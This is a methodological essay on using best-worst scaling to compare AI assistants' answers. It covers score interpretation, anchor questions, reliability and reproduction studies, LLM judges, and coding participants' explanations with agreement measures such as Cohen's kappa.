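An assistant's score also depends on which assistants it is compared with. Suppose the researcher replaces D with a stronger assistant, E, whose value on quality is 1. Using the fitted values for the other three, the maxdiff model predicts that A's score would fall from 0.31 to 0.06 and B's from 0.11 to −0.12, even though their answers are the same. If one assistant scores 0.31 in one study and another scores 0.06 in a different study, readers can't tell from the scores which is better unless both studies used the same competitors and the same questions. Researchers should always publish a score with a list of the assistants it was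 measured against.

### When opinion is divided

Subtracting the worst picks from the best picks can hide strong disagreement. These three patterns would all give an assistant the same score in a study with 72 sets:

| Times best | Times worst | Times neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 68 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 16 | 38 | 0.03 |
| 34 | 32 | 6 | 0.03 |

Participants hardly noticed the first assistant but reacted strongly to the third in almost every set. A company might reasonably offer the third as an option for the people who like it, but no one could tell that from a score of 0.03.

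In the study of weekend trips, Louviere and colleagues asked Sydney residents which destinations they were most and least likely to visit. The residents picked an upmarket Sydney hotel as best 939 times and as worst 951 times, so its overall score was almost exactly zero. Individual scores, on a scale from −5 to 5, varied more for the hotel than for the other five destinations, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3.9. A hotel in their own city evidently appealed to some people and not at all to others. Participants also reported an average of 5.1 trips to Sydney in the past year, compared with 5.5 for the South Coast, which had the second-highest score. Researchers who interpreted the hotel's score as indifference would have badly misjudged demand.

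Fitting the maxdiff model to everyone's picks together does not solve this, because the fitted values depend on the same differences as the scores. But the model can help detect the problem. Marley and colleagues show that, if the model holds, multiplying the probability of picking one answer as best and another as worst by the probability of the reverse gives the same result for every pair of answers in the set. With the values 1, 0, 0 and −1, that result is always about 0.002. Now suppose that half of participants pick A as best and D as worst, and the other half do the opposite. The product for A and D is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the product for B and C is zero. To check this, the researcher has to record each participant's best and worst picks as a pair, as well as the totals.

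The simplest remedy is to report both counts next to the score, as in the table for the four assistants. Breaking the counts down by participant and by question also helps. A's 12 best picks for tone could all come from two participants who chose it for every question, which would suggest a difference in taste. Or they could come from all twelve participants on a single question, perhaps the only one where a formal manner was appropriate. It would make sense for A's developers to adapt its tone to the question only in the second case.

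### Asking which answers are acceptable

The researcher has to ask directly whether any of the answers was good enough. Market researchers call this an anchor question because it fixes a point on the scale that separates acceptable items from unacceptable ones. Lattery (2010) explains the need for it in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, using two imaginary people who rank a list of product features in the same order. They would make identical best and worst picks even though one considers every feature important and the other considers none important.

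*Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers, 2021) reports two studies in which scores alone did not show what people were likely to do. In the first, 496 people compared nine organisations they might donate to, and in the second, 306 people compared nine ways to protect the environment. On average, participants were likely to donate to only two of the organisations but to adopt all nine environmental measures. Eating less meat was above the threshold for likely action despite a clearly negative score, while the animal rights group PETA was below it despite a slightly positive one.

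An anchor question can follow each set or come at the end of the survey. Louviere's version follows each set and asks whether all, some or none of the items are acceptable. Participants in Lattery's study took an average of 4.3 seconds per set to answer it. "Some" was the most common response, and it doesn't show whether the middle items are acceptable. Beisecker and colleagues used sets of three items and tried asking either how many were acceptable or only whether the middle one was. The question about the middle item produced the most consistent responses. Participants classified 92 per cent of the organisations and 89 per cent of the environmental measures the same way each time, compared with 82 and 74 per cent when asked for a number. The wording made little difference to which items passed on average.

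Asking at the end is quicker if the items are short. Lattery's participants needed about 19 seconds to go through a list of 20 features. But in a study of AI answers with four assistants and six questions, participants would have to reread 24 full answers. It is better to put a tick box under each answer and ask, directly after the best and worst picks, "Which of these answers, if any, would be good enough to follow as they stand?" Participants then judge all four answers when they have just read them. For tone, the question could be which answers they would be content to receive.

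The threshold still depends partly on the other items, though. Lattery's participants were stricter when they saw ten features on a screen than when they saw four. Where the two methods could be compared, about a fifth of judgments changed from "very important" after a set of four to not very important on the list of ten, and about 4 per cent changed in the other direction. Lattery suggests that people compared the features on the screen with one another even though the question asked about each one separately. Participants may likewise tick a mediocre answer because the other three are worse. A concrete standard such as "good enough to follow as they stand" should reduce this effect but probably won't remove it.

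People may also be too generous when nothing depends on their response. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, had 448 people compare 16 video games and say which they would buy. For about half of them, the survey choices could determine a real purchase if they won a draw. Those choices correctly predicted 64 to 66 per cent of later decisions in which a real game was at stake, compared with 46 to 50 per cent for the hypothetical choices, which also overstated demand. Whether the anchor question came after each set or at the end made no significant difference. Someone who marks advice on removing candle wax from a coat as acceptable doesn't risk ruining a coat, so the share of acceptable answers in a survey may well be higher than the share people would actually follow.

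Even so, the ticks can change how a researcher reads the ranking. If participants in the invented study accept D's answers in 65 of 72 sets, D is still usable for most purposes despite ranking last on quality. Ranking first is no reason to recommend A if participants accept its answers in only 20 of the 72 sets.

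## How reliable best-worst choices are

Scores from a best-worst study are repeatable if another group of people would produce much the same scores. They are valid if they measure what the researcher wants to measure, such as how easy an answer is to follow. Participants who always picked the longest answer as best and the shortest as worst would produce perfectly repeatable scores, but those scores would measure length. Most research on the method has tested repeatability, because researchers rarely have the true scores they would need to test validity.

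### The case for the method

The best-known evidence comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who scored their 3,207 English words and phrases using both a rating scale and best-worst scaling. Twenty online workers rated how positive or negative each term was from -4 to 4, and ten judged each best-worst set. Each method used about 64,000 judgments, counting the two picks in a set as one.

They measured repeatability as split-half reliability. This means dividing the judgments at random into two halves, calculating the scores from each half separately and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the halves agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the invented study of four assistants, the best picks minus the worst picks for quality came to 22, 8, -6 and -24. Two random splits of those 72 sets could look like this:

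| | A | B | C | D | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split, one half | 14 | 2 | -2 | -14 | 0.93 |
| First split, other half | 8 | 6 | -4 | -10 | |
| Second split, one half | 15 | -3 | 1 | -13 | 0.56 |
| Second split, other half | 7 | 11 | -7 | -11 | |

The same data can give a correlation of 0.93 or 0.56 because, with only four assistants, the result depends heavily on chance. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results are much steadier because they had thousands of terms and averaged over 100 random splits.

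Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the rating scale, and needed only about 30 per cent as many judgments to reach 0.95. The gap in reliability was widest with about five judgments per term or fewer, which is encouraging for small studies. Individual workers were also inconsistent with the rating scale. When they rated 180 of the terms again, a few minutes to a few days later, they gave a different rating in 37 per cent of cases, and these ratings differed by 1.27 points on average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report no such test for best-worst picks.

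Best-worst scaling may save less than 70 per cent of the work even when it needs only 30 per cent as many judgments, because a worker reads four terms to judge a set but only one to give a rating. With equal numbers of judgments, each term got 20 ratings but appeared in sets 80 times. The saving disappears if judging a set takes more than 3.3 times as long as giving a rating. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from another task that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories.

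The advantage was greatest for linguistically complex phrases. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. These phrases are only a few words long, so they are weak evidence that the advantage would be even greater for whole answers. Reliability probably fell with both methods partly because the phrases were similar to one another, and small differences are harder to reproduce than large ones.

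With enough judgments, the two methods often produce nearly the same scores. Their scores had a correlation of 0.93 in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's full data, and Burton and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation for group impressions of faces. The choice of method therefore matters most when there are few judgments.

### Testing validity

Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, tested whether best-worst scores were also more valid. Psychologists collect judgments about words partly to predict how quickly other people recognise those words in experiments. Participants judged how pleasant, emotionally arousing and concrete 1,040 words were, and how early in life they thought they had learned them. Hollis and Westbury then compared how well the best-worst scores and existing scores from other methods predicted recognition times.

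With one to four judgments per word, best-worst scaling predicted recognition times better than ratings did for all four properties. The difference was clearest for the age at which people learn words, where the full best-worst scores accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in recognition times, compared with 35 per cent for direct estimates of age. But for pleasantness, the two methods did equally well at eight judgments per word, and ratings did slightly better at sixteen. Pleasantness is almost the same property as the sentiment that Kiritchenko and Mohammad studied, so their more repeatable best-worst scores were not necessarily more valid.

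Even the better predictions are hard to interpret. If two methods differ only in random error, their results should converge as judgments accumulate. For three of the four properties, the results seemed to be levelling off at different points, and Hollis and Westbury concluded that the methods were partly measuring different things. For example, best-worst scores for age correlated more strongly with word length than direct estimates did (0.50 compared with 0.44). Children tend to learn short words first, so the stronger correlation could reflect greater accuracy, or participants could have been using length as a shortcut. Hollis and Westbury checked both sets of scores against four sources on when children actually learn words, and neither method was reliably closer. They recommend using more than one method because a bias specific to one method is otherwise hard to notice.

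A study of AI answers could easily have the same problem. Seeing four answers side by side makes differences in length and layout obvious. If everyone reacts to these differences the same way, the scores become more repeatable without becoming a better measure of quality.

### From words to whole answers

Short terms are much easier to compare than long answers. Hollis and Westbury's online participants judged 20 sets of words in about a minute, or three seconds per set, while reading four 300-word answers takes about five minutes. An answer can also be excellent in one paragraph and wrong in the next, so two careful readers can disagree about how good it is. Four competent answers may differ only slightly, whereas a list of thousands of words includes very pleasant and very unpleasant ones.

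People seem to agree less about replies than about simpler texts. Han and colleagues had online workers use a slider to rate how positive or negative a product review was, and the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. When workers used the same slider to judge replies in conversations, the correlation between workers was only about 0.3. These are different statistics, but the gap is large. Ratings of answers can still be very consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers from language models, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967.

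The most direct test on conversational replies gives little support to best-worst scaling. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had four groups of 40 workers judge how readable and coherent three early language models' replies to 50 Reddit conversations were. One group used a six-point rating scale and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two used magnitude estimation, giving each reply a number relative to a reference reply written by a person. The reference had a value of 100 for one group and a value calculated by software for the other.

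Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, repeated the experiment with new participants. Both teams measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, where values near 1 mean that participants' scores are highly consistent:

| Method | Readability, 2019 | Readability, 2022 | Coherence, 2019 | Coherence, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
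| Six-point rating scale | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference of 100 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Ranking did worse than magnitude estimation in both studies. The 0.95 in the first study was not statistically significant. The rating scale did poorly in the first study but as well as any other method in the second, so the second study did not replicate the finding that it is inferior.

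These results are weaker evidence against best-worst scaling than they look. Participants had to rank all the replies, including the middle ones, which best-worst scaling avoids. The intraclass correlation may also favour ratings. If one conversation has only good replies and another only bad ones, ratings capture the difference but rankings don't, and participants' agreement about it raises the reliability of the ratings. Ratings could therefore appear more reliable without distinguishing the replies within one conversation any better, which is the purpose of a best-worst study.

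In the first study, scores for readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79 when the reference value was 100, which led Santhanam and Shaikh to suspect that participants had relied on the reference too much. In the second, Braggaar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06, so the suspicion remains unconfirmed. With ranking, the correlation was 0.50 in the first study and 0.48 in the second. People who ranked replies consistently treated the two criteria as related, which could reflect a halo effect or a real overlap.

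For large collections, a slider may take less work than best-worst scaling. Han and colleagues developed a version of best-worst scaling that sorts items into finer and finer groups over several rounds. It ranked product reviews well, but each round requires judging the whole collection again. Single slider ratings came closer to this ranking than ratings on a seven-point scale or clicks on a blank line did. Averages of ten slider ratings correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings, the same as for the seven-point scale. Han and colleagues concluded that researchers can comfortably use direct ratings instead. However, they used the best-worst ranking as the standard for judging the slider, so the comparison shows that the slider is a good substitute but not that it is better. The extra work also matters less if a study has only four answers per question, because one set covers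 them all.

### One experiment, repeated twice

In 2021 Ratish Puduppully and Mirella Lapata presented a system that wrote reports on basketball games from the games' statistics. As part of their evaluation, online workers compared its reports with those of three other systems and with reports written by people. Two teams repeated this comparison in 2023 for ReproHum, a project that checks whether human evaluations of language technology give the same results when other researchers run them.

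The first team was van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues at Tilburg University, who published *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?* (2023). The four systems and the human writers had each produced 20 reports. These five sources can be paired in ten ways, and each pairing gave 20 pairs of reports, or 200 in total. Three workers judged each pair on grammar, coherence and repetition, for a total of 1,800 judgments. The team used the original task pages and had 216 participants, compared with 206 in the original study, but paid more than twice as much per judgment as that study had.

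Workers saw two reports at a time and picked the better one. The original study and the reproductions call this best-worst scaling because they scored each system by subtracting its losses from its wins. But it is a paired comparison, so the experiment tests the scoring and the judgments of online workers more than it tests sets of four. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that the original researchers may have avoided larger sets because comparing so many long texts would have overwhelmed people. The same concern would apply to most AI answers.

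Workers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.04 for grammar, 0.13 for coherence and 0.20 for repetition, while the original study had reported 0.47. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also calculated how often workers agreed with the majority of the three people who judged the same pair. Workers matched the majority 76 to 79 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 75 per cent expected from random clicking. Three people clicking at random all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so on average three quarters of their clicks match the majority.

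The ranking changed even more. One system, which put names and numbers into a fixed template, was the worst on all three criteria in the original study and the best on all three in Tilburg. The correlations between the old and new scores were slightly negative (-0.21, -0.10 and -0.05), although each is based on only five sources.

Arvan and Parde (2023), in *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, ran the same experiment at the University of Illinois Chicago with 262 workers and got the opposite result. These are the scores from all three studies, converted to the scale from -1 to 1:

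| Reports | Criterion | Original | Tilburg | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template system | Grammar | -0.62 | 0.17 | -0.23 |
| Template system | Coherence | -0.53 | 0.25 | -0.20 |
| Template system | Repetition | -0.37 | 0.44 | -0.06 |
| Human writers | Grammar | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Human writers | Coherence | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Human writers | Repetition | 0.31 | -0.02 | 0.06 |

The template system ranked last again in Chicago, and the correlation with the original scores was 0.90, so the two reproductions contradict each other on the ranking. Both found that individual workers' judgments were barely consistent (alpha in Chicago was -0.011) and that the differences between the human writers and the systems were much smaller than in the original study. Neither confirmed that Puduppully and Lapata's system was the best.

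The Chicago result is not fully independent of the Tilburg one. Both teams checked for careless workers after each batch and excluded them from later ones. For coherence, they treated workers as careless if they preferred a template report to one written by a person. Arvan and Parde ran their study second and also excluded the workers the Tilburg team had already identified, so they started without some of the workers who preferred template reports. This may explain part of the difference between the rankings.

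Also, these workers were probably not careless. The template reports were short lists of players and their scores, which may be easier to follow for someone who wants only the facts. When van Miltenburg and colleagues read the reports for two of the games, they found that Puduppully and Lapata's system had repeated the same shooting percentages several times in one report. A worker therefore had good reason to prefer the template report for avoiding repetition. A check based on the researcher's own view of which answer is better can remove the disagreement that the study should measure. It is safer to exclude people who fail to follow instructions, or to use an answer that is plainly about something else as the check.

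Some screening is still necessary, because careless workers are common online. About 30 per cent of Hollis and Westbury's online participants failed their checks, compared with three of about 180 in the laboratory. In Tilburg, a judgment should have taken about 90 seconds, but the median time was 49 minutes, which suggests that many workers left the page open while doing other things.

Random clicking probably can't explain the two rankings. In each study, a system's score on one criterion came from 240 judgments (four opponents, 20 reports and three workers). If people clicked at random, about 95 per cent of scores would be within 0.13 of zero, but the template system scored 0.44 for repetition in Tilburg and -0.23 for grammar in Chicago. However, this calculation assumes the judgments are independent. In Tilburg, one worker made 36 judgments on a single criterion while others made only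 one, so a few busy workers with strong preferences could have shifted the scores considerably. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend having everyone judge an equal and larger number of items, such as 50, so that researchers can check each person's consistency. They also suspect that both their study and the original were too small, with an estimated 64 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

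The low alphas are not directly comparable with the 0.98 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad reported, which is a split-half reliability. Alpha measures how well individual workers agree, while split-half reliability measures how repeatable the scores are after averaging many workers' judgments. Averages can be stable even if individuals often disagree, as long as there are enough people and they are similar to those in the next study. A study with eight participants averages over few people, so it should report both measures.

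### When an LLM makes the picks

LLM judges can make thousands of best-worst choices cheaply. They also have some of the same problems with rating scales as people do. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing one feature of a rating scale, such as its format, shifted a model's scores by about 0.10 after conversion to a common scale and moved about 20 per cent of texts into a different category. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models' ratings of single answers also vary from run to run and cluster near the top of the scale, with many ties. Best-worst scaling avoids these ties and doesn't require choosing a rating scale.

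A model can pick the best answer more reliably when it compares whole answers directly than when it rates each one separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge that rated answers separately, using 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) with four answers to each. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between questions, and the judge gave both answers the same rating in 67 per cent of pairs. Choosing the answer with the highest rating achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have brought. In a separate test with two answers per question, having the judge compare them directly raised this from 21 to 61 per cent. Landesberg tested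 direct comparison on pairs, so it is unclear whether picking the best and worst of four would work as well.

The early evidence for best-worst picks by models comes from emotion in tweets. Bagdon and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Scores from its best-worst picks had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores, compared with 0.66 for the best of its rating prompts. But the human scores also came from best-worst picks, made on the same sets of tweets. On news headlines that people had rated on a scale, best-worst scaling was only marginally ahead of rating with the standard prompts (both correlations round to 0.68). It fell behind (0.69 against 0.73) when the prompts covered all six emotions at once, as the original human task had. A model may therefore appear more accurate simply because it uses the same method as the people it is compared with.

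The biodiversity study, *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, compared the picks themselves. Foresters in Bavaria had described in 1845 how common various animals were in their districts. Seven postgraduates and three language models read four of these descriptions at a time and picked the ones that indicated the most and the least common animal. Each person judged 50 sets. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

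| Who was compared | Average kappa for both picks |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.41 |
| A person and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 |
| A person and Ministral-8B, a small model | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |

A kappa of 0.43 means that two people made the same best and worst picks in roughly half the sets, compared with one in twelve if they had picked at random. This agreement is modest for descriptions mostly three to ten words long, and full answers are likely to produce more disagreement. The two larger models, both since superseded, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

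GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each other more than the people did. The researchers suggest that the task may be easier for models, or that the two models are similar. If the models share a bias, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The researchers also could not check the picks against a reliable count of the animals.

Bagdon and colleagues point out that asking one model repeatedly tests its consistency, not how close it is to the truth, and that three runs of one model can't replace three people with different experiences. Giving the model more sets with new combinations of tweets improved the results slightly, but doubling the number of judgments raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.78 to 0.79.

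Researchers can also test models against people's best-worst scores. *Sycophantic Praise* did this for the intensity of praise, converting the scores to a scale from 1 to 7 to match the models' ratings. But the converted scores still show only how the sentences compare with one another, so a model that correctly rated all of them as mild would appear to be wrong.

In a small study of AI answers, an LLM judge can pick from the same sets as the participants. The researcher should run the judge several times, with the answers in a different order each time, to see how often it repeats its picks. The researcher should also compare how often the judge agrees with participants to how often participants agree with one another. If both rates are about half, the judge is behaving much like another participant, including any tendency to favor long or confident answers.

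## Coding the explanations

In the invented study of four assistants, A did best on quality but worst on tone, with participants picking it as worst in 28 of 72 sets. Its developers would want to know what bothered people about its tone. If participants explain both picks in every set, there are 144 explanations of tone to read, and a researcher who summarises them from memory will mostly remember the striking ones. Coding requires the researcher to consider every explanation and leaves a record that others can check.

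### From first labels to a codebook

The researcher starts by reading all the explanations once without labelling any of them. Otherwise the first few can determine what the researcher looks for in the rest. On a second reading, the researcher gives each idea a short label that stays close to the participant's own words. These eight invented explanations concern two of the six questions, how to get wax out of a wool coat and how to tell a child that the dog has died:

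| No. | Question | Pick | Explanation | First labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | A, worst | "It reads like a manual." | like a manual |
| 2 | Dog | A, worst | "Cold, and it never says what to do if she asks where he is now." | cold; missing advice |
| 3 | Dog | B, best | "It starts by saying sorry, as a friend would." | sympathetic |
| 4 | Dog | C, worst | "Not a word about how awful this is." | no sympathy |
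| 5 | Coat | A, worst | "It explains what an iron is. I'm 54." | talks down |
| 6 | Coat | A, best | "No fuss, straight to the steps." | to the point |
| 7 | Coat | D, worst | "Three lines of chat before it gets to the wax." | too chatty |
| 8 | Coat | B, best | "Friendly without overdoing it." | friendly |

Explanation 2 contains two ideas, so it needs two labels. The second idea is about content, although the question was about tone. The researcher should label it anyway, because such remarks show that participants were judging the answers on more than the criterion they were given.

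The number of labels grows quickly at this stage. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 coded passages from interviews and online reviews, which had 680 different codes between them. The passages covered subjects from museums to laptops, which explains part of the variety, but 144 explanations of tone could still easily produce 50 labels. Most would apply to only one or two explanations, so the researcher has to merge them.

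Two complaints can be merged into one code if the developers would respond to both in the same way. They would respond to "like a manual", "cold" and "no sympathy" by making the answer warmer, so all three can be coded as "cold". "Talks down" should stay separate, because adding warmth to a condescending answer could make it worse. "Sympathetic" and "friendly" can be coded as "warm", at least until there are enough explanations to tell sympathy for a loss from general friendliness.

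The researcher should also record whether each remark is praise or a complaint. The pick usually makes this clear, but not always. Someone might explain a worst pick with "the kindest of the four, but it goes on and on", which praises the answer's warmth and complains about its length.

Each code then needs an entry in the codebook, such as this one:

| Part of the entry | Code: cold |
|---|---|
| Definition | The participant finds that the answer lacks warmth or sympathy. |
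| Examples | "It reads like a manual." "Not a word about how awful this is." |
| Does not cover | Remarks that the answer treats the reader as ignorant. Use "talks down". |
| Boundary rule | A complaint about bullet points counts only if the participant says that they make the answer feel impersonal. Otherwise use "layout". |

The boundary rule matters most because, although two coders will hardly disagree about "this is so cold", they may well disagree about "just a list". Such disagreements are hard to foresee, so the researcher should write the rules while coding, whenever an explanation could reasonably go under either of two codes.

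### Recoding and grouping

The codebook will change as the researcher works through the explanations. If explanation 5 came early, for example, the researcher may have coded it as "cold" because the code "talks down" did not exist yet. Once the codebook is stable, the researcher therefore has to recode all 144 explanations. Shuffling them also helps, because if the researcher coded them question by question, a code invented late could seem to apply only to the later questions.

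Coders should not know which assistant an explanation is about, since a coder who expects an assistant to be cold will find coldness more easily. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shuffled the explanations and kept each participant's choice in a separate file that no coder saw. In a best-worst study, it is better to hide the assistant's identity but show whether the participant picked it as best or worst, because otherwise a coder can't tell whether "very direct" is praise or a complaint.

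The last step is to group the codes into themes, most simply by subject. "Cold", "warm" and "talks down" could go under "attitude to the reader", and "to the point" and "too chatty" under "small talk". This is enough to organise a table, but it explains little.

A theme can also express an idea that connects remarks on different subjects. Participants complained that A was cold about the dead dog and that D was chatty about the coat. These seemingly opposite complaints both make sense if people want an answer's manner to suit the occasion. The same idea explains why someone praised A's lack of fuss about the coat. It is also better guidance for A's developers than "be warmer", which could drive away people who like A's brisk answers to practical questions.

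To separate quality from preference, the researcher can group the codes by whether someone else could check the remark against the answer. For example, anyone can check whether A's answer about the dog says what to do if the child asks where he is now, but whether the answer is cold depends on how the reader feels about it. This is not a problem for tone, where the study is meant to measure readers' reactions. But if most of the reasons for picks on quality were reactions such as "sounds professional", the quality scores would probably reflect what participants liked more than how correct and complete the answers were.

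### The dispute over agreement scores

Researchers disagree about whether a second coder should be able to reproduce the first one's work. Thematic analysis means finding patterns in texts through codes and themes, and Braun and Clarke's *One size fits all?* describes three kinds. "Coding reliability" approaches use a fixed codebook and several independent coders, and measure how well the coders agree. "Reflexive" thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, uses no codebook, and one researcher can do it alone. "Codebook" approaches keep a structured list of codes but do not usually treat agreement as a measure of quality.

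In reflexive analysis, the researcher gets to know the texts, codes them, drafts themes, revises them, defines and names them, and writes the report, often returning to earlier phases. Braun and Clarke argue that meaning depends on context and that the researcher's own background is a resource for interpreting it, not a source of error. A second coder with a different background would notice different things, and neither coder would be wrong. They therefore call demonstrating reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" in this kind of analysis. They also object to the phrase "themes emerged" because it hides the researcher's part in creating the themes.

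A second coder can still be useful on this view. In *The Impact of Allergic Rhinitis on Australian Adults in an Urban Setting*, which used reflexive analysis, a second researcher independently coded some of the interviews. The two researchers discussed their differences as alternative readings and used them to develop the themes, without calculating an agreement score.

The main arguments for measuring agreement are consistency and communication. UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) says that a reliable coding system is clear enough for other people to apply, and that consistent coding reduces subjectivity. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that checking agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate, but acknowledges that some researchers consider it inappropriate. Researchers also face outside pressure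 to demonstrate rigour. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, observes that health research, long dominated by quantitative methods, still calls for numerical measures of it. Braun and Clarke's own article opens with a reviewer who wanted to know how they had avoided bias.

Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of result. "Eight of twelve participants found A cold" is a count, and a reader can reasonably ask whether another coder would also have counted eight. "People want the manner to suit the occasion" is an interpretation. Its value depends on whether it makes sense of the explanations, and two coders could agree on every code without either of them thinking of it.

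For most best-worst studies, coding for counts is the better choice, because the researcher wants to compare the codes with the picks. Braun and Clarke's article partly supports this. They discuss a study that aimed to identify positive and negative aspects of routine outcome monitoring (regular checks on patients' progress) in a mental health service, and suggest that a codebook or coding reliability approach might have suited it better than their own reflexive approach. Reasons for best and worst picks divide into positives and negatives in much the same way. A researcher can still add an interpretation, but should not describe the counting as reflexive analysis. Braun and Clarke complain that many papers cite them for codebooks, agreement scores and theme frequencies, none of which they recommend.

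### Working out Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders independently decide whether the code "cold" applies to each of 40 explanations:

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Coder 1: no | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 40 |

They agree on 12 + 20 = 32 of the 40 explanations, or 0.80. But they would agree on some even if they assigned the code without reading anything. Coder 1 says yes to 17/40 = 0.425 of the explanations and coder 2 to 15/40 = 0.375. At those rates, both would say yes by chance in 0.425 × 0.375 = 0.16 of cases and no in 0.575 × 0.625 = 0.36, which makes 0.52 in total. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

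kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Whether a kappa of 0.58 is good depends on whose labels the researcher uses. UCSB Research Data Services call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "fair" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "moderate", but Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, treat 0.61 as the conventional boundary for "substantial" agreement. With only forty explanations, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.33 to 0.84, so any of these labels would be more precise than the data justify.

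Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. Suppose two coders read 40 explanations and the code "overconfident" is rare. Both apply it to one explanation, coder 1 alone applies it to two others, and coder 2 alone applies it to one more. They agree on 37 of the 40 explanations, or 0.93, but kappa is only 0.36. Chance agreement is already 0.88 because both coders leave the code off almost every explanation.

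Tang and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they compared a language model's coding of 60 interviews with mathematics teachers to codes that two experts had agreed on. For one mathematical idea, agreement was 0.93 but kappa was 0.20. When they ran the model ten times and used its most frequent answer, agreement rose to 0.97, a difference of about two interviews, and kappa rose to 0.49. They recommend reporting several measures, including Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare codes and was already 0.97 when kappa was 0.20. Printing the four counts behind each kappa would also help readers of a small study see how much it depends on one or two explanations.

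The eight disagreements about "cold" are more useful than the score. If five of them concern bullet points, the boundary rule is unclear, and the coders can improve it and recode. They should then measure agreement on explanations they have not discussed, because they already know the answers for the old ones. Tang and colleagues kept revision and measurement separate. The instructions they chose for their model reached a kappa of 0.74 in a trial on five interviews but 0.49 on the 60 new ones. Chance may explain part of the drop because the trial was so small, but reporting only the 0.74 would have greatly overstated how well the instructions worked.

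### Joining the codes to the picks

Once the coding is complete, the researcher can reveal which assistant each explanation was about and tabulate the codes. The invented results for tone could look like this, with the number of mentions followed by the number of participants who made them:

| Reason | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst picks** | 28 | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Cold | 14 (8 people) | 1 (1) | 5 (4) | 2 (2) |
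| Talks down | 11 (2) | 0 | 2 (2) | 3 (2) |
| Too chatty | 0 | 5 (4) | 4 (3) | 9 (6) |
| **Best picks** | 12 | 28 | 18 | 14 |
| Warm | 0 | 15 (9) | 7 (5) | 3 (3) |
| To the point | 9 (6) | 2 (2) | 6 (5) | 4 (3) |

Participants mentioned "cold" and "talks down" almost equally often for A, but eight of the twelve called A cold, while only two said that it talked down to them. Those two said so on nearly every question. They may have noticed something the others missed, or they may be more sensitive to it. Either way, the eleven complaints came from two people, and the researcher should not present them as independent. The researcher also can't add the numbers of people across a row, because the same person may have complained about several assistants.

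How often a reason comes up also depends on how many worst picks an assistant received. Participants called D too chatty nine times and B only five times, but they picked D as worst on tone 18 times and B ten times, so chattiness came up in half of the worst picks for both. Developers who want to know how often chattiness gets an assistant picked as worst should compare 9 of 72 sets with 5 of 72. For deciding what to fix first, the share of their own assistant's worst picks is more useful.

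Breaking the table down by question can test the idea that an answer's manner should suit the question. If seven of the 14 complaints about A's coldness concern the dead dog question, and most of the praise for getting to the point concerns the coat question, the results fit that idea. If people call A cold on every question, A has a more general problem.

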